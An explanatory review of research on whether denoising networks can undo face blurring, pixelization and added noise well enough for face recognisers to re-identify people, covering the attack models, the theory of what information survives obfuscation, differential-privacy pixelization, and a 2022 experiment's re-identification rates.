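# Can denoisers undo blurring, pixelization and added noise well enough to re-identify faces?

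## How faces are obfuscated, restored and recognised

Face obfuscation changes an image to hide who is in it. The usual methods are blurring and pixelization, which turns the face into a coarse mosaic; researchers also study adding random noise. All three degrade the face without erasing it completely, so someone can try to restore it with a denoiser. A denoiser is a neural network trained on pairs of obfuscated and clear images to estimate the clear image from the obfuscated one. Despite the name, the same sort of network also works on blurred and pixelized images. The restored image can then go to a recogniser, a model that compares the face with those of known people and returns the best match. The question is how often that match is right, and how much of the success comes from the denoiser.

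Denoising can make blurred faces much easier to recognise. In *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning*, Parnami, Usama and colleagues (2022) lightly blurred photographs of 1,000 celebrities and tested them on a recogniser that had learned the same people's faces from clear pictures. It identified the right person in 7.34% of the blurred photographs, 54.01% after denoising, and 68.12% of unblurred photographs. The same denoiser helped much less with pixelated faces, so its effect depends on the kind of obfuscation as well as its strength.

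### Who relies on obfuscation

News organisations blur victims and offenders in pictures of crime scenes, and people who post photographs of civil unrest blur the protesters (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*). YouTube added automatic face blurring in 2012 and suggested using it on protest footage to keep activists anonymous (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016, *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*). The same paper shows that a neural network could pick the right person out of 40 more than half the time from faces blurred with YouTube's tool.

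Human rights groups blur faces for similar reasons, and some others. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (2026), shirin anlen and Gabi Ivens, of WITNESS and Human Rights Watch, explain that a blur protects a witness or a child and, unlike a black square, keeps a human presence in the picture, but they no longer trust it. Since 2024, Human Rights Watch has filmed the backs or shadows of people who need anonymity, so that the recording never contains an identifiable face.

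Publishers of image datasets release millions of photographs for training computer vision models, and they need to hide faces and licence plates while keeping the pictures useful. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, describes the standard routine, in which a detector finds each face and software blurs that region.

*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argued that the deblurring methods of the day could undo camera shake or slight defocus, but that a strong blur effectively removed facial detail. It added that Google had blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without any major incident of deblurring. Zhai and colleagues have since reported identifying 95.9% of heavily blurred faces, though in a test where the attacker's database held other photographs of the same people.

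Social media users are lukewarm about methods for hiding faces. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) compares fifteen such methods, and its published 2024 version includes a survey of 450 regular social media users. Over 60% said that automatic face recognition on social media worried them, but no method averaged above 0.45 when they rated, from 0 to 1, whether they would use it themselves.

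### The three obfuscations and their settings

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Every obfuscation method works by doing arithmetic on these numbers.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, so that near pixels count for more than far ones. For a neighbour i columns and j rows away the weight is

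G(i, j) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²)

Two settings govern the strength. The kernel size K is the width in pixels of the square window over which the program averages, always an odd number so that the window has a centre; some programs ask instead for a radius r, with K = 2r + 1. The standard deviation σ (sigma) fixes how slowly the weights fall off. A wide window with a small σ would do little, since the far pixels would carry almost no weight, and for this reason the common image libraries OpenCV and PyTorch compute σ from K:

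σ = 0.3 × ((K − 1) × 0.5 − 1) + 0.8

Todt and colleagues' experiments use a kernel of 29, which gives σ = 4.7. Zhai and colleagues count a kernel of 81, which gives σ = 12.5, as heavy.

These numbers are not directly comparable across studies. The Python library PIL takes a radius, but its blur only approximates a Gaussian. Mahloujifar and colleagues found from its code that it averages three times along the rows and three times down the columns, rounding after every pass. The effect of a blur also depends on the size of the face. A 29-pixel window covers about an eighth of the width of a face 224 pixels across, but a quarter of the width of one half that size. Mahloujifar and colleagues account for this by setting the radius in proportion to the diagonal of the hidden region. For single digits, they use a tenth of the diagonal for the weaker blur and a seventh for the stronger.

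Pixelization lays a grid over the face and fills each cell with the average colour of the pixels inside it. Some researchers report the width of a cell in pixels, b, and others report the number of cells across the face. Pixelization hides more as b increases or the number of cells decreases. Todt and colleagues leave 16 cells across a 224-pixel face, so each cell is 14 pixels wide. Parnami and colleagues vary b from 2 to 10, and Mahloujifar and colleagues go as far as a single cell, which replaces the whole face with its average colour.

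Additive Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each of a pixel's three colour values, drawn afresh each time from a bell curve centred on zero. Its only setting is the curve's standard deviation, σ, on the 0 to 255 scale. This σ is unrelated to the σ of a blur. At σ = 40, about a third of the values change by more than 40. At σ = 200, the strongest level Parnami and colleagues tried and the only one in Todt and colleagues' comparison, the random amount is often as large as the whole range from black to white. Unlike blur and pixelization, noise gives a different output each time it is applied to the same image. A fourth method, DP-Pix, pixelates the image and then adds noise, in an amount calculated to meet a formal privacy guarantee.

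Unlike blurring, pixelization or added noise, a solid black box removes everything inside it, so a recogniser can only guess from whatever part of the face is left uncovered.

### How a recogniser puts a name to a face

A recogniser first uses a neural network called a detector to find the face and draw a box around it. The program then aligns the face by rotating it until the eyes are level, cropping it to a square and resizing it to a standard format, which is 224 by 224 pixels in Todt and colleagues' pipeline. The recognition network then converts the square into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that serve as the face's coordinates in an abstract space. Two photographs of the same person should be close together in that space, and photographs of different people far apart.

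The network learns this in training. FaceNet, an early model that is still common, was trained on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Each training step moved the embeddings of the matching pair closer together and the third further away. ArcFace's training requires an angular margin between one person's embeddings and everyone else's. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that ArcFace is the most common recogniser in research on hiding faces.

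The last stage compares the new face with a gallery, a set of labelled face images of known people. The simplest method gives the new face the name attached to the gallery image with the nearest embedding. Parnami and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on 20 clear photographs of each person. Both methods perform identification, which means choosing one name out of many. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face De-identification*, distinguish this from verification, which only decides whether two pictures show the same person.

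A public recognition model is one that outsiders can obtain. Anyone can download pretrained models such as FaceNet and ArcFace, and companies sell recognition as a service, such as Amazon's Rekognition. A downloaded model can embed the face of a person who was not in its training data, but it can name only people in a gallery of labelled faces, which someone has to supply. In *Revelio*, the published version of their 2025 paper, Zhai, Wang and colleagues list authoritarian governments, AI companies and social media platforms as holders of labelled face databases, and note that small academic groups have also assembled large ones.

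Obfuscation can disrupt any of these stages, including the first, because a detector may fail to find a heavily obfuscated face. Most laboratory tests avoid this problem. Todt and colleagues, for example, detected and aligned every face before obfuscating it, so that detection errors could not make an obfuscation look safer than it was. Someone who has only the published picture must find the face another way, though a person can usually see where the blur is.

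### Three attacks

Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003) sought a way to share surveillance video without exposing the people in it. Their paper, *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, named naive and parrot recognition, two of the attacks that researchers still use as benchmarks, and both predate the denoise-first attack.

| Attack | What goes to the recogniser | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must possess |
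|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The obfuscated image as it is | Nothing about the obfuscation | A recogniser for clear faces and a gallery of clear photographs |
| Parrot | The obfuscated image as it is | That someone has altered the image | A way to apply the same obfuscation, and a gallery altered to match |
| Denoise-first | The denoiser's estimate of the clear image | That someone has altered the image | A way to apply the same obfuscation, clear photographs of any people for training the denoiser, and a gallery of clear photographs |

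The naive attack is the weakest, and Todt and colleagues complain that many proposals for hiding faces were tested only against it. Blurring is easy to see, so anyone who cares enough to identify a blurred face will notice it and adapt their attack.

The parrot attack adapts the recogniser to obfuscated faces. Its gallery, and sometimes its training data, consists of faces obfuscated in the same way as the target, so it can identify the target without reconstructing the clear face. Todt and colleagues saw a drawback in giving recognition networks obfuscated input, which they are not designed for, and expected better results from restoring the image and leaving the recogniser unchanged.

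That is the denoise-first attack, and much of its appeal is that it requires little. In Todt and colleagues' set-up, the attacker doesn't know the obfuscation method or its settings and only needs to be able to run it, as a user can when a social media site automatically blurs uploaded pictures. The training photographs don't have to show the people being identified. In the main experiment, the denoisers were trained on 4,500 people and tested on 300 others. Because the output resembles an ordinary photograph, the recogniser and its gallery need no changes. Todt and colleagues tested this by enrolling people with both clear and obfuscated photographs. Averaged over their fifteen obfuscation methods, recognisers correctly identified 49.2% of restored faces with a clear gallery and 27.1% with an obfuscated one.

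The denoiser has to replace the detail that obfuscation removed, using its prior, which is what it has learned about faces in general or about particular people. A prior learned only from strangers can produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody or to the wrong person. A prior that includes other photographs of the target helps much more, and Zhai and colleagues' 95.9% comes from a test of this kind. Other attackers know more about the obfuscation instead, such as the one Mahloujifar and colleagues assume, who has the exact blurring code and its settings. Some dataset publishers release both with their pictures.

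### Reading a re-identification rate

The re-identification rate is the share of test images for which the recogniser correctly identifies the person from the gallery. It means little without lower and upper reference rates for comparison.

The baseline for recognition is random guessing, which is right once in N tries among N people. Chance was therefore 0.5% for the 200 faces in Newton and colleagues' experiments, 2.5% for McPherson and colleagues' 40, and 0.1% for Parnami and colleagues' 1,000. The 7.34% at the start is about 73 times better than guessing, so the blur was less successful than that low figure suggests.

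The ceiling is the recognition rate on clear photographs, which varies considerably between tests. It was 68.12% for Parnami and colleagues, while *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) reports 89% for ArcFace on unprotected greyscale pictures from the same celebrity collection. Newton and colleagues had a ceiling of 100%, but only because their gallery contained the same photographs they were testing. They wanted to measure the effect of obfuscation alone, without the ordinary errors of 2003 software.

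All of these figures come from closed-set tests, in which the pictured person is always in the gallery. In an open-set test the person may be missing, so the recogniser must be able to return no match, usually by rejecting candidates whose embeddings are too far from that of the pictured face. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 200 employees joined a demonstration, and has pictures of 1,000 obfuscated faces from the crowd, ten of which belong to employees. Suppose the attack names six of those ten correctly, a rate of 60%, and one stranger in twenty resembles some employee closely enough to be matched. About 50 of the 990 strangers would then be given an employee's name, so only six of the company's roughly 56 matches would be correct.

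A closed-set figure applies to an attacker who has a short list and is sure the person is on it, such as a manager who knows that the blurred face in a leaked photograph belongs to someone on the night shift. It overstates how well an attacker could identify a face in a crowd. But failing to find a match does not make the pictured person safe. Zhai and colleagues point out that an attacker with no photograph of the victim can still publish the restored face and wait for a relative, friend or employer to recognise it.

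## What theory says can be recovered

How much of a face a denoiser can restore depends on what the obfuscation left in the picture. Simple arithmetic gives a good idea of how much remains after blurring, pixelization or added noise.

### Blur

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. Gaussian blur leaves each pattern in place and lowers its contrast. If the stripes repeat f times per pixel (f = 1/16 for stripes that repeat every 16 pixels), the share of the contrast that survives is

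exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Gaussian blur weakens each spatial frequency in a picture but never removes one completely. With exact arithmetic, someone who knew σ, the standard deviation of the blur, could divide each frequency by the share that remains and recover the original picture.

The share falls very quickly as the stripes get finer. On a face 256 pixels wide, the light and heavy blurs that Zhai and colleagues tested, with kernels of 37 pixels (σ = 5.9) and 81 pixels (σ = 12.5), leave these shares:

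| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left at K = 37 | Contrast left at K = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 96% | 83% |
| 64 pixels | 85% | 47% |
| 32 pixels | 51% | 5% |
| 16 pixels | 7% | 0.0006% |

To save the blurred picture, a program must round its values to whole numbers. The strongest possible 16-pixel pattern swings 127.5 levels either side of mid-grey. After the light blur it still swings by almost 9 levels, and rounding does it little harm. After the heavy blur it swings by less than a thousandth of a level, and rounding erases it. (A real kernel cuts the bell curve off at its edges, which leaves a faint ripple of about 0.03%, but that is still only 0.04 of a level.)

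Division then no longer works. Restoring the 16-pixel pattern after the heavy blur would mean multiplying it, and its rounding errors, by about 170,000. After the light blur the factor is only 15, which turns a typical rounding error of 0.3 levels into about 4. This is why the Meta team's reversal attack could undo much of the blur on digits and licence plates but did worse against stronger blur.

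Mahloujifar and colleagues treat full-precision blur as losing no information, which is correct for the blur formula. Zhai and colleagues write of irreversible information loss, which is correct for a heavily blurred image file. Even the heavy blur keeps most of the contrast in the broadest patterns, such as the outline of the head and the large areas of light and shade. We can't determine by arithmetic whether those patterns are enough to distinguish one person from another.

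### Pixelization

Pixelization has no inverse, even with perfect arithmetic. A cell of four pixels with the values 100, 100, 100 and 100 has the same average as one with 0, 200, 0 and 200, so both look the same in the mosaic. *PULSE* (2020), a method for sharpening low-resolution faces, searches for a realistic face that would shrink to the image it is given. For the same reason, many other detailed faces would shrink to exactly that image.

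Pixelization replaces each cell of an image with a single colour. The faces in Parnami and colleagues' experiments are 84 pixels square, or 7,056 pixels in all. Cells 2 pixels wide reduce each face to 1,764 colours, cells 6 pixels wide to 196, and cells 10 pixels wide to about 70.

A grid of 196 colours holds far too little information to rebuild the face, but it may hold enough to identify the person. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers, and the grid can hold 4,704. Many of those bits describe lighting, pose or hair, but a parrot attack needs only a few that differ reliably between people.

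Rebuilding the face requires a prior. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that pixelizing a mosaic a second time changes nothing, so the mosaic is itself a picture that would produce the published image. A search that looks only for consistency with that image can therefore return the mosaic unchanged.

A mosaic isn't necessarily safer than a blur, even though a blur can in theory be inverted and a mosaic can't. On a 256-pixel face, the finest pattern a mosaic 16 cells wide can show is a light cell beside a dark one, which repeats every 32 pixels. The heavy blur leaves 5% of the contrast in patterns of that size and almost none in finer ones, so both keep detail down to roughly the same size.

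All this applies to a single picture. In a video, the face moves relative to the grid, so each frame gives averages over slightly different parts of the face. Zhai and colleagues describe earlier work that needed several frames to restore pixelized video this way.

### Added noise

Noise leaves the face in the picture but hides it under random changes to the pixels. The changes are as likely to be upward as downward, so they tend to cancel when pixels are averaged. The average of n noisy pixels has noise of σ/√n, so noise with σ = 40 falls to 5 over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. At σ = 200, reaching 5 takes 1,600 pixels, a 40 by 40 patch that would cover almost a quarter of an 84 by 84 picture.

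Averaging helps only where neighbouring pixels have the same underlying colour, as on a cheek or forehead. Across the edge of an eyelid, it mixes skin with eye. A denoiser learns from its training pairs which pixels belong together, so it can average widely on smooth skin and narrowly near an edge. It recovers fine detail least well because few pixels share it.

Saving the noisy picture in an ordinary file also cuts off values below 0 or above 255. At σ = 200 this affects a large share of pixels. A black area would then average about 70 and a white one about 185. The contrast shrinks by more than half, but light areas are still lighter on average than dark ones, and someone who knows σ can correct for the shrinkage.

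### DP-Pix and what it guarantees

DP-Pix draws one random amount of noise for each cell and adds it to every pixel there, so averaging within the cell removes none of it.

Fan (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Image Publication*, set the amount of noise so as to satisfy differential privacy, a standard from the study of databases. Two pictures count as neighbours if they have the same dimensions and differ in at most m pixels. A random procedure A gives ε-differential privacy if, for any neighbours I₁ and I₂ and any possible output O,

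Pr[A(I₁) = O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(I₂) = O]

At ε = 3, e^ε is about 20, so one original can be at most about 20 times as likely as a neighbouring one to have produced the published picture. Smaller values of ε lower this limit.

The noise has to be large enough to cover the biggest difference that m pixels can make. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white moves the average of its cell by 255/b², where b is the width of the cell. Changing m pixels moves the cell averages by at most 255m/b² in total. Dividing by ε gives the scale of the noise:

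255m / (b²ε)

The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve, and its scale is the average size of the random change. Parnami and colleagues used m = 1 and ε = 3, which gives a noise scale of 21.25 grey levels for 2-pixel cells, 2.36 for 6-pixel cells and 0.85 for 10-pixel cells. With 10-pixel cells, the average change is less than one level, so the result is practically an ordinary mosaic. The formal guarantee is still the same for all three cell sizes because it depends only on ε and m, as *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* notes.

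With m = 1, the guarantee prevents an observer from telling with much confidence whether a single pixel was black or white, but photographs of two different people differ in thousands of pixels. Croft, Sack and Shi (2021), in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, explain that the bound weakens to e^(dε) for originals d steps apart. For two 84×84-pixel faces that differ everywhere, the bound is e^21,168, which is too large to rule anything out.

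For the guarantee to cover the whole face, m would have to be the number of pixels in it. Croft and colleagues give the example of a face 100 pixels square, for which m would be 10,000. For the 84-pixel face with 6-pixel cells and ε = 3, the noise scale would be 16,660, while pixel values span a range of only 255. Even if a single cell covered the whole face, its average shade would need noise with a scale of 85. Colour would triple the noise, because each pixel then has three values that can change.

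Fan meant m to be set to the number of pixels that need hiding. About 120 pixels cover the eyes in one collection of small face photographs, and about 360 cover a pedestrian in surveillance footage. The guarantee covers only a patch of that size, so an attacker may still identify the person from the rest of the face. Tests of DP-Pix with m = 1 therefore measure how well a lightly noised mosaic resists recognition, which the guarantee does not address.

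Publishing a picture repeatedly also weakens the protection. If someone publishes two separately noised copies, each with ε = 3, the two together have the weaker guarantee of ε = 6. Fan notes that this quickly weakens the guarantee for video, and suggests obfuscating the face once and pasting the result into every later frame.

### Four propositions about telling people apart

Mahloujifar and colleagues put all of these obfuscations in one framework. They think ordinary differential privacy is too strict for faces, since it would make any two people's pictures nearly indistinguishable. They ask how much closer an obfuscation M brings two particular people's pictures.

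In their framework, P_k is the distribution of all the photographs one could take of person k, in different poses and lighting, and M(P_k) is the distribution of the same photographs after obfuscation. The distance between two people is the Rényi divergence of their distributions,

D_α(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ P^α Q^(1−α)

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The number α sets how much weight falls on pictures that are common for one person and rare for the other. The aim is that, after obfuscation, every person should lie within a small divergence ε of at least N others.

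| Obfuscation | Proposition | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) = D_α(P_k, P_l) | Two people stay as distinguishable as they were | The blur runs at full precision, so that no two pictures have the same result |
| Cropping (a solid box) | D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) = 0 | Nothing distinguishes them any more | The box covers all the private information |
| Pixelization | D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) ≤ D_α(P_k, P_l) | They become harder to tell apart, or stay the same | None |
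| DP-Pix | D_α(M(P_k), M(P_l)) ≤ α · W₂(P_k, P_l)² / σ² | More noise forces them closer together | The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for each cell |

W₂ in the last row is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average distance needed to move one person's photographs to turn them into the other's. All four propositions assume that the obfuscation covers the entire image, so they don't account for clues from unobscured clothes or background.

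The proposition about blur doesn't hold for saved image files. Once rounding makes two different faces identical after blurring, only the weaker inequality in the pixelization row applies. The heavy blur in the earlier example is easily strong enough for this to happen. The weaker inequality doesn't guarantee that pixelization makes people harder to tell apart. If all of one person's pictures were black and all of another's white, they would be as easy to tell apart after pixelization as before. Mahloujifar and colleagues expect real faces to overlap more after pixelization, but how much more depends on the faces.

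The DP-Pix bound, which uses Gaussian noise instead of Fan's Laplace noise, can fail when α is greater than 1. For example, with one-pixel cells, two people's pictures could be identical except that one pixel is brighter by 10σ in a tenth of the second person's pictures. At α = 2, the bound is 20, but the divergence of the second person from the first is about 95. The rare bright pictures identify the second person, but the Wasserstein distance gives them little weight because it is an average. The bound holds at α = 1, where the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

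### What a denoiser can add

The pixelization inequality is a case of a general principle, the data processing inequality: no processing of an observation can increase the information it contains. Let y be the person, x the obfuscated photograph and z the denoised version. Since the denoiser computes z from x alone,

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells us about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement about errors for a choice between two classes. A classifier that knows the true probabilities makes at least as few errors on the original observation as on any processed version of it. The reason is simple. Any rule for naming people from restored photographs becomes a rule for obfuscated ones if the denoiser runs as its first step, so the best rule for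 obfuscated photographs can't be worse.

A denoiser therefore adds no information about this photograph. But real recognisers are far from ideal, and a denoiser can help them in two ways.

One benefit of denoising, which Todt and colleagues hoped for, is that it can turn the image into one that a recogniser for clear faces can use. Without it, the recogniser may produce a nearly meaningless embedding even when the blurred image retains plenty of identifying information. Turgeman and Tirer regard this benefit as obvious and study the harder case, in which the classifier has trained on the same kind of noisy images it is tested on.

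Even there, processing helps. In their model each of two classes is a cloud of points in d dimensions, and the classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from N examples and picks the nearer centre. Its probability of error is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where S measures how far apart the clouds are, and Q(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds t. The processing discards dimensions that contain only noise, which reduces d and leaves S alone. With S = 2.25 and 100 examples of each class, halving d from 2,000 to 1,000 cuts the error from about 26% to 20%. As the number of examples grows, both figures fall towards 6.7%, the error of a classifier that knows the true centres, and the advantage disappears.

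A denoiser also helps by bringing in a prior learned from photographs, and it can learn the useful dimensions without labels. Turgeman and Tirer tested a real denoiser, trained on 15,000 clear, unlabelled images, on noisy pictures of ten kinds of object. It reduced the classifier's errors, most with intermediate amounts of training data. Converting the pictures into embeddings reduced errors further than denoising did, which suggests that an attacker who only wants a name may not need a clear picture.

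In principle, a parrot attack with unlimited labelled examples would do at least as well as any attack that denoises first. Denoising could still help real attackers, because they have few labelled examples of each person.

For the same reason, denoising a DP-Pix image cannot violate its formal guarantee, as Parnami and colleagues note. But the guarantee covers only images that differ in at most m pixels, so a denoiser can still raise the re-identification rate without violating the guarantee.

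### Recovering a face and inventing one

Suppose a woman has a small mole on her cheek, and the obfuscated photograph would be the same without it. A denoiser that always gives the same output for the same input must draw the mole in both cases or in neither, so it will be wrong in one of them. A denoiser can recover a detail only if what survives in the photograph determines it. Any other detail is a guess from the prior, though it may be a good guess, because the surviving shading makes some features more likely than others.

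Training a denoiser to minimise squared pixel error pushes its output towards an average. Parnami and colleagues' denoiser is trained this way to predict the difference between the obfuscated and the clear image. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to belong to a dark eyebrow, with a value of 40, or to the skin beside it, with a value of 200. Guessing 120 gives a squared error of 6,400 either way. Picking 40 or 200 at random is exactly right half the time and off by 160 the other half, for an average squared error of 12,800. The network therefore learns to output 120, a grey that matches neither the eyebrow nor the skin.

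Blau and Michaeli describe the general case in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017). The estimate with the least squared error is the average of all the originals that could explain the image, weighted by their likelihood, and an average of real faces may not look like a real face. In their example with handwritten digits, this estimate was blurry, although the originals were crisp black and white.

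Sharper results have a cost. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the current form of the trade-off as

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the squared error of the averaged image, and P* is its distance from realism. P is the distance from realism that one is willing to accept, up to P*. Perfect realism (P = 0) adds P*² to the squared error, which at most doubles it, as in the eyebrow example. Compromises in between blend the averaged image with a perfectly realistic one.

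Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a similar result for uncertainty, which they measure by how widely the errors spread. No method can reduce uncertainty below a minimum inherent in the obfuscated image, and a restoration that looks perfectly realistic has at least twice that minimum. They use the term "hallucinations" for the resulting realistic-looking details that were absent from the original.

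These results concern pixels, but a face recogniser compares embeddings. A change of lighting alters every pixel without changing the person's identity, and a small shift in the corner of an eye might matter a great deal even though it alters few pixels. The theory therefore does not settle whether a smooth reconstruction or a sharp one with guessed detail is easier to identify. The smooth one avoids false detail but looks less like the photographs the recogniser was trained on.

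Recent restoration systems have the same limit. *HDRFace* (2026) shows cases in which the damaged input had already lost the details that identify a person. The system still produced coherent, realistic faces, but with slightly shifted eye shapes and imperfect beards, hair and earrings.

*IConFace* (2026) supplies the missing evidence from other photographs of the same person. A prior that already includes the target can do something similar. Zhai and colleagues rely on this, since a network trained on other photographs of the victim may reproduce that person's memorized features. The mole could then be correct even though the blur removed all trace of it, provided that the coarse evidence led to the right person. If it led to someone else, the network would fill in that person's features, and the face would look just as convincing.

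## The 2022 experiment that measured each obfuscation before and after denoising

Parnami and colleagues wanted people to be able to send obfuscated pictures to a cloud service and still get accurate answers. To find out whether their method put those people at risk of re-identification, they obfuscated photographs of 1,000 people in four ways, at five strengths each, and ran the same recogniser before and after denoising.

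### A denoiser for a cloud service

The service classifies images for customers who can supply only a few labelled examples of each category, a setting called few-shot learning. One possible use is an app that checks a user's face at login. The customer doesn't trust the server, so the customer's device obfuscates every picture before uploading it. On the server, a denoiser partly restores the picture, and a second network, the encoder, converts it into an embedding. The server averages the embeddings of each category's labelled examples and gives a new picture the label of the nearest average.

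This arrangement gives the denoiser to the party the customer distrusts. Parnami and colleagues hoped to train the denoiser to produce embeddings good enough for classification without recovering the original picture, and they used the re-identification test to check whether they had succeeded.

### How the denoiser works

They adapted a network called DnCNN, which Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, designed to remove random noise from photographs. DnCNN uses residual learning, which means that it predicts the change made to the picture instead of the clear picture itself. If x is the clear picture and y the obfuscated one, the network R estimates the difference y − x, and subtracting that estimate gives the restored picture:

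x̂ = y − R(y)

If noise has raised a pixel from 130 to 142, the network should output 12. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that this difference is easier to learn than the whole picture. They argued that a slightly noisy picture is already close to the clean one, so the network only has to produce numbers near zero instead of learning to copy nearly everything unchanged.

Training minimises the squared error of the estimated difference over N pairs of pictures:

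L_denoise = (1 / 2N) · Σ ‖R(yᵢ) − (yᵢ − xᵢ)‖²

An error of 5 in the difference is also an error of 5 in the restored pixel, so this is the same as squared pixel error. On 68 test photographs with noise of σ = 25, DnCNN's restorations had about 14% less squared error than those of BM3D, a leading method that did not use a neural network.

The difference y − x can be something other than noise. Zhang and colleagues trained a single network to remove noise, sharpen enlarged low-resolution pictures and repair damage from JPEG compression. Parnami and colleagues could therefore use the same design for blur and pixelization, where the network predicts the missing detail with its sign reversed.

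They made the network much smaller, though. Each layer of DnCNN computes a pixel from the 3 by 3 block around it in the layer before, so a network of d layers computes each output pixel from a window 2d + 1 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues used 17 layers, a window of 35 pixels, for noise of up to σ = 50, and noted that stronger noise usually calls for a larger window. Parnami and colleagues used 8 layers for noise from σ = 40 to σ = 200. With the same 3 by 3 filters, that gives a window of 17 pixels on pictures 84 pixels wide, too narrow to include both eyes. At σ = 200, averaging the entire window would blur a whole eye into one colour and still leave noise of about 12 levels.

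A narrow window also limits what the network can infer. Todt and colleagues distinguish inversion, which undoes the obfuscation directly, from reconstruction, which fills gaps using regularities in faces, for example by inferring the colour of one eye from the other. Parnami and colleagues' denoiser could use only regularities within its 17-pixel window.

They trained the denoiser and the encoder together. In each round they drew five celebrities and five labelled photographs of each, obfuscated everything, and asked the two networks to label further photographs of the same five people. If d(q, c) is the distance from the embedding of photograph q to the average for celebrity c, the probability given to c is

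P(c | q) = exp(−d(q, c)) / Σₙ exp(−d(q, n))

The classification loss is −log P for the correct celebrity, and the total loss is

L = L_denoise + L_class

The two terms therefore trained the denoiser both to restore pixels accurately and to keep whatever distinguished one celebrity from another. The second term was fairly weak training for identification, because the task involved only five people at a time, the encoder was their own small network, and the training used no signal from the recogniser they later used as the attacker. Weighting the two terms differently made little difference to classification accuracy as long as neither weight was zero.

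### The re-identification test

Parnami and colleagues drew 1,000 people at random from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and 30 photographs of each. They used 20 clear photographs of each person for training and the other ten for testing, which gave 10,000 tests at each setting. They fine-tuned FaceNet on the clear training pictures and trained a classifier to match FaceNet's embeddings to the 1,000 names. They then tested the classifier on the obfuscated test pictures (the naive attack) and on denoised versions of them (the denoise-first attack).

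The rate on clear pictures was 68.12%, which is low for FaceNet, and random guessing would score 0.1%. *DP-Shield*, by Saleem, Reilly and Fan, two of whom also worked on this experiment, reports a very similar test. It also used 1,000 people, FaceNet and the same kind of classifier, but reached 94.18% on one collection of clear faces and 82.72% on another. Its pictures were greyscale and 160 pixels wide. The collection and the quality of the pictures evidently matter a good deal.

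| Obfuscation | Setting | Obfuscated | After denoising | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.12% | – | – |
| Blur | r = 2 | 7.34% | 54.01% | +46.67 |
| Blur | r = 3 | – | – | +23.33 |
| Pixelization | b = 2 | 53.73% | – | – |
| Pixelization | b = 4 | – | – | +10.14 |
| Pixelization | b = 6 | 4.82% | – | – |
| Noise | σ = 40 | 8.54% | 42.09% | +33.55 |
| Noise | σ = 80 | – | – | +7.96 |
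| Noise | σ = 120 | 5.11% | – | – |
| DP-Pix | b = 2 to 10 | Low throughout | Low throughout | Little change |

Here r is the blur radius, b is the width of a mosaic cell in pixels, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A dash marks a value that does not apply or that Parnami and colleagues show only on a chart.

The increases in the last column must be percentage points, although Parnami and colleagues write them as plain percentages ("23.33%") and elsewhere in the paper use "% gain" for relative improvements. Blurred pictures at r = 3 scored below 7.34%, so a relative rise of 23.33% would be less than two points. Yet they describe it as a larger increase than the 10.14% for pixelization, which they call moderate.

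Denoising recovered about three quarters of the recognition lost to blur at r = 2, and more than half of that lost to noise at σ = 40. It helped much less with pixelization, and it helped less with every obfuscation as the strength increased.

The naive attack alone makes noise look more protective than it is. Before denoising, the rate for noise at σ = 40 was 8.54%, close to the 4.82% for a mosaic of 6-pixel cells. After denoising, the noisy pictures reached 42.09%, while the 6-pixel mosaics stayed below 15%, because denoising added less as the cells grew, and only 10.14 points at 4 pixels.

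Parnami and colleagues found that denoising generally made the pictures look better, even in cases such as DP-Pix with 2-pixel cells, where the re-identification rate hardly changed. No one could therefore have judged the risk by looking at the pictures.

### Why light blur defeated the recogniser

The jump at r = 2 suggests that the blurred pictures still contained plenty of evidence about identity, and arithmetic supports this. Parnami and colleagues describe their blur as a kernel 2r + 1 pixels wide, or 5 pixels at r = 2, but they used the image library Pillow, the current version of PIL, which treats the radius as the standard deviation of the blur. The blur at r = 2 is therefore somewhat stronger than the kernel width suggests, and about as strong, relative to the width of the picture, as the lighter of Zhai and colleagues' two blurs. It leaves 73% of the contrast in patterns that repeat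 every 16 pixels and 29% in those that repeat every 8. Rounding to whole numbers loses little more information at that level of blur.

FaceNet failed on more than nine blurred faces in ten, probably because it was trained on sharp faces and couldn't usefully embed blurred ones. If so, much of the denoiser's gain came from correcting this mismatch. Parnami and colleagues make the same argument about their few-shot classifiers, which do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image, but they did not test it on FaceNet, so the explanation remains an inference.

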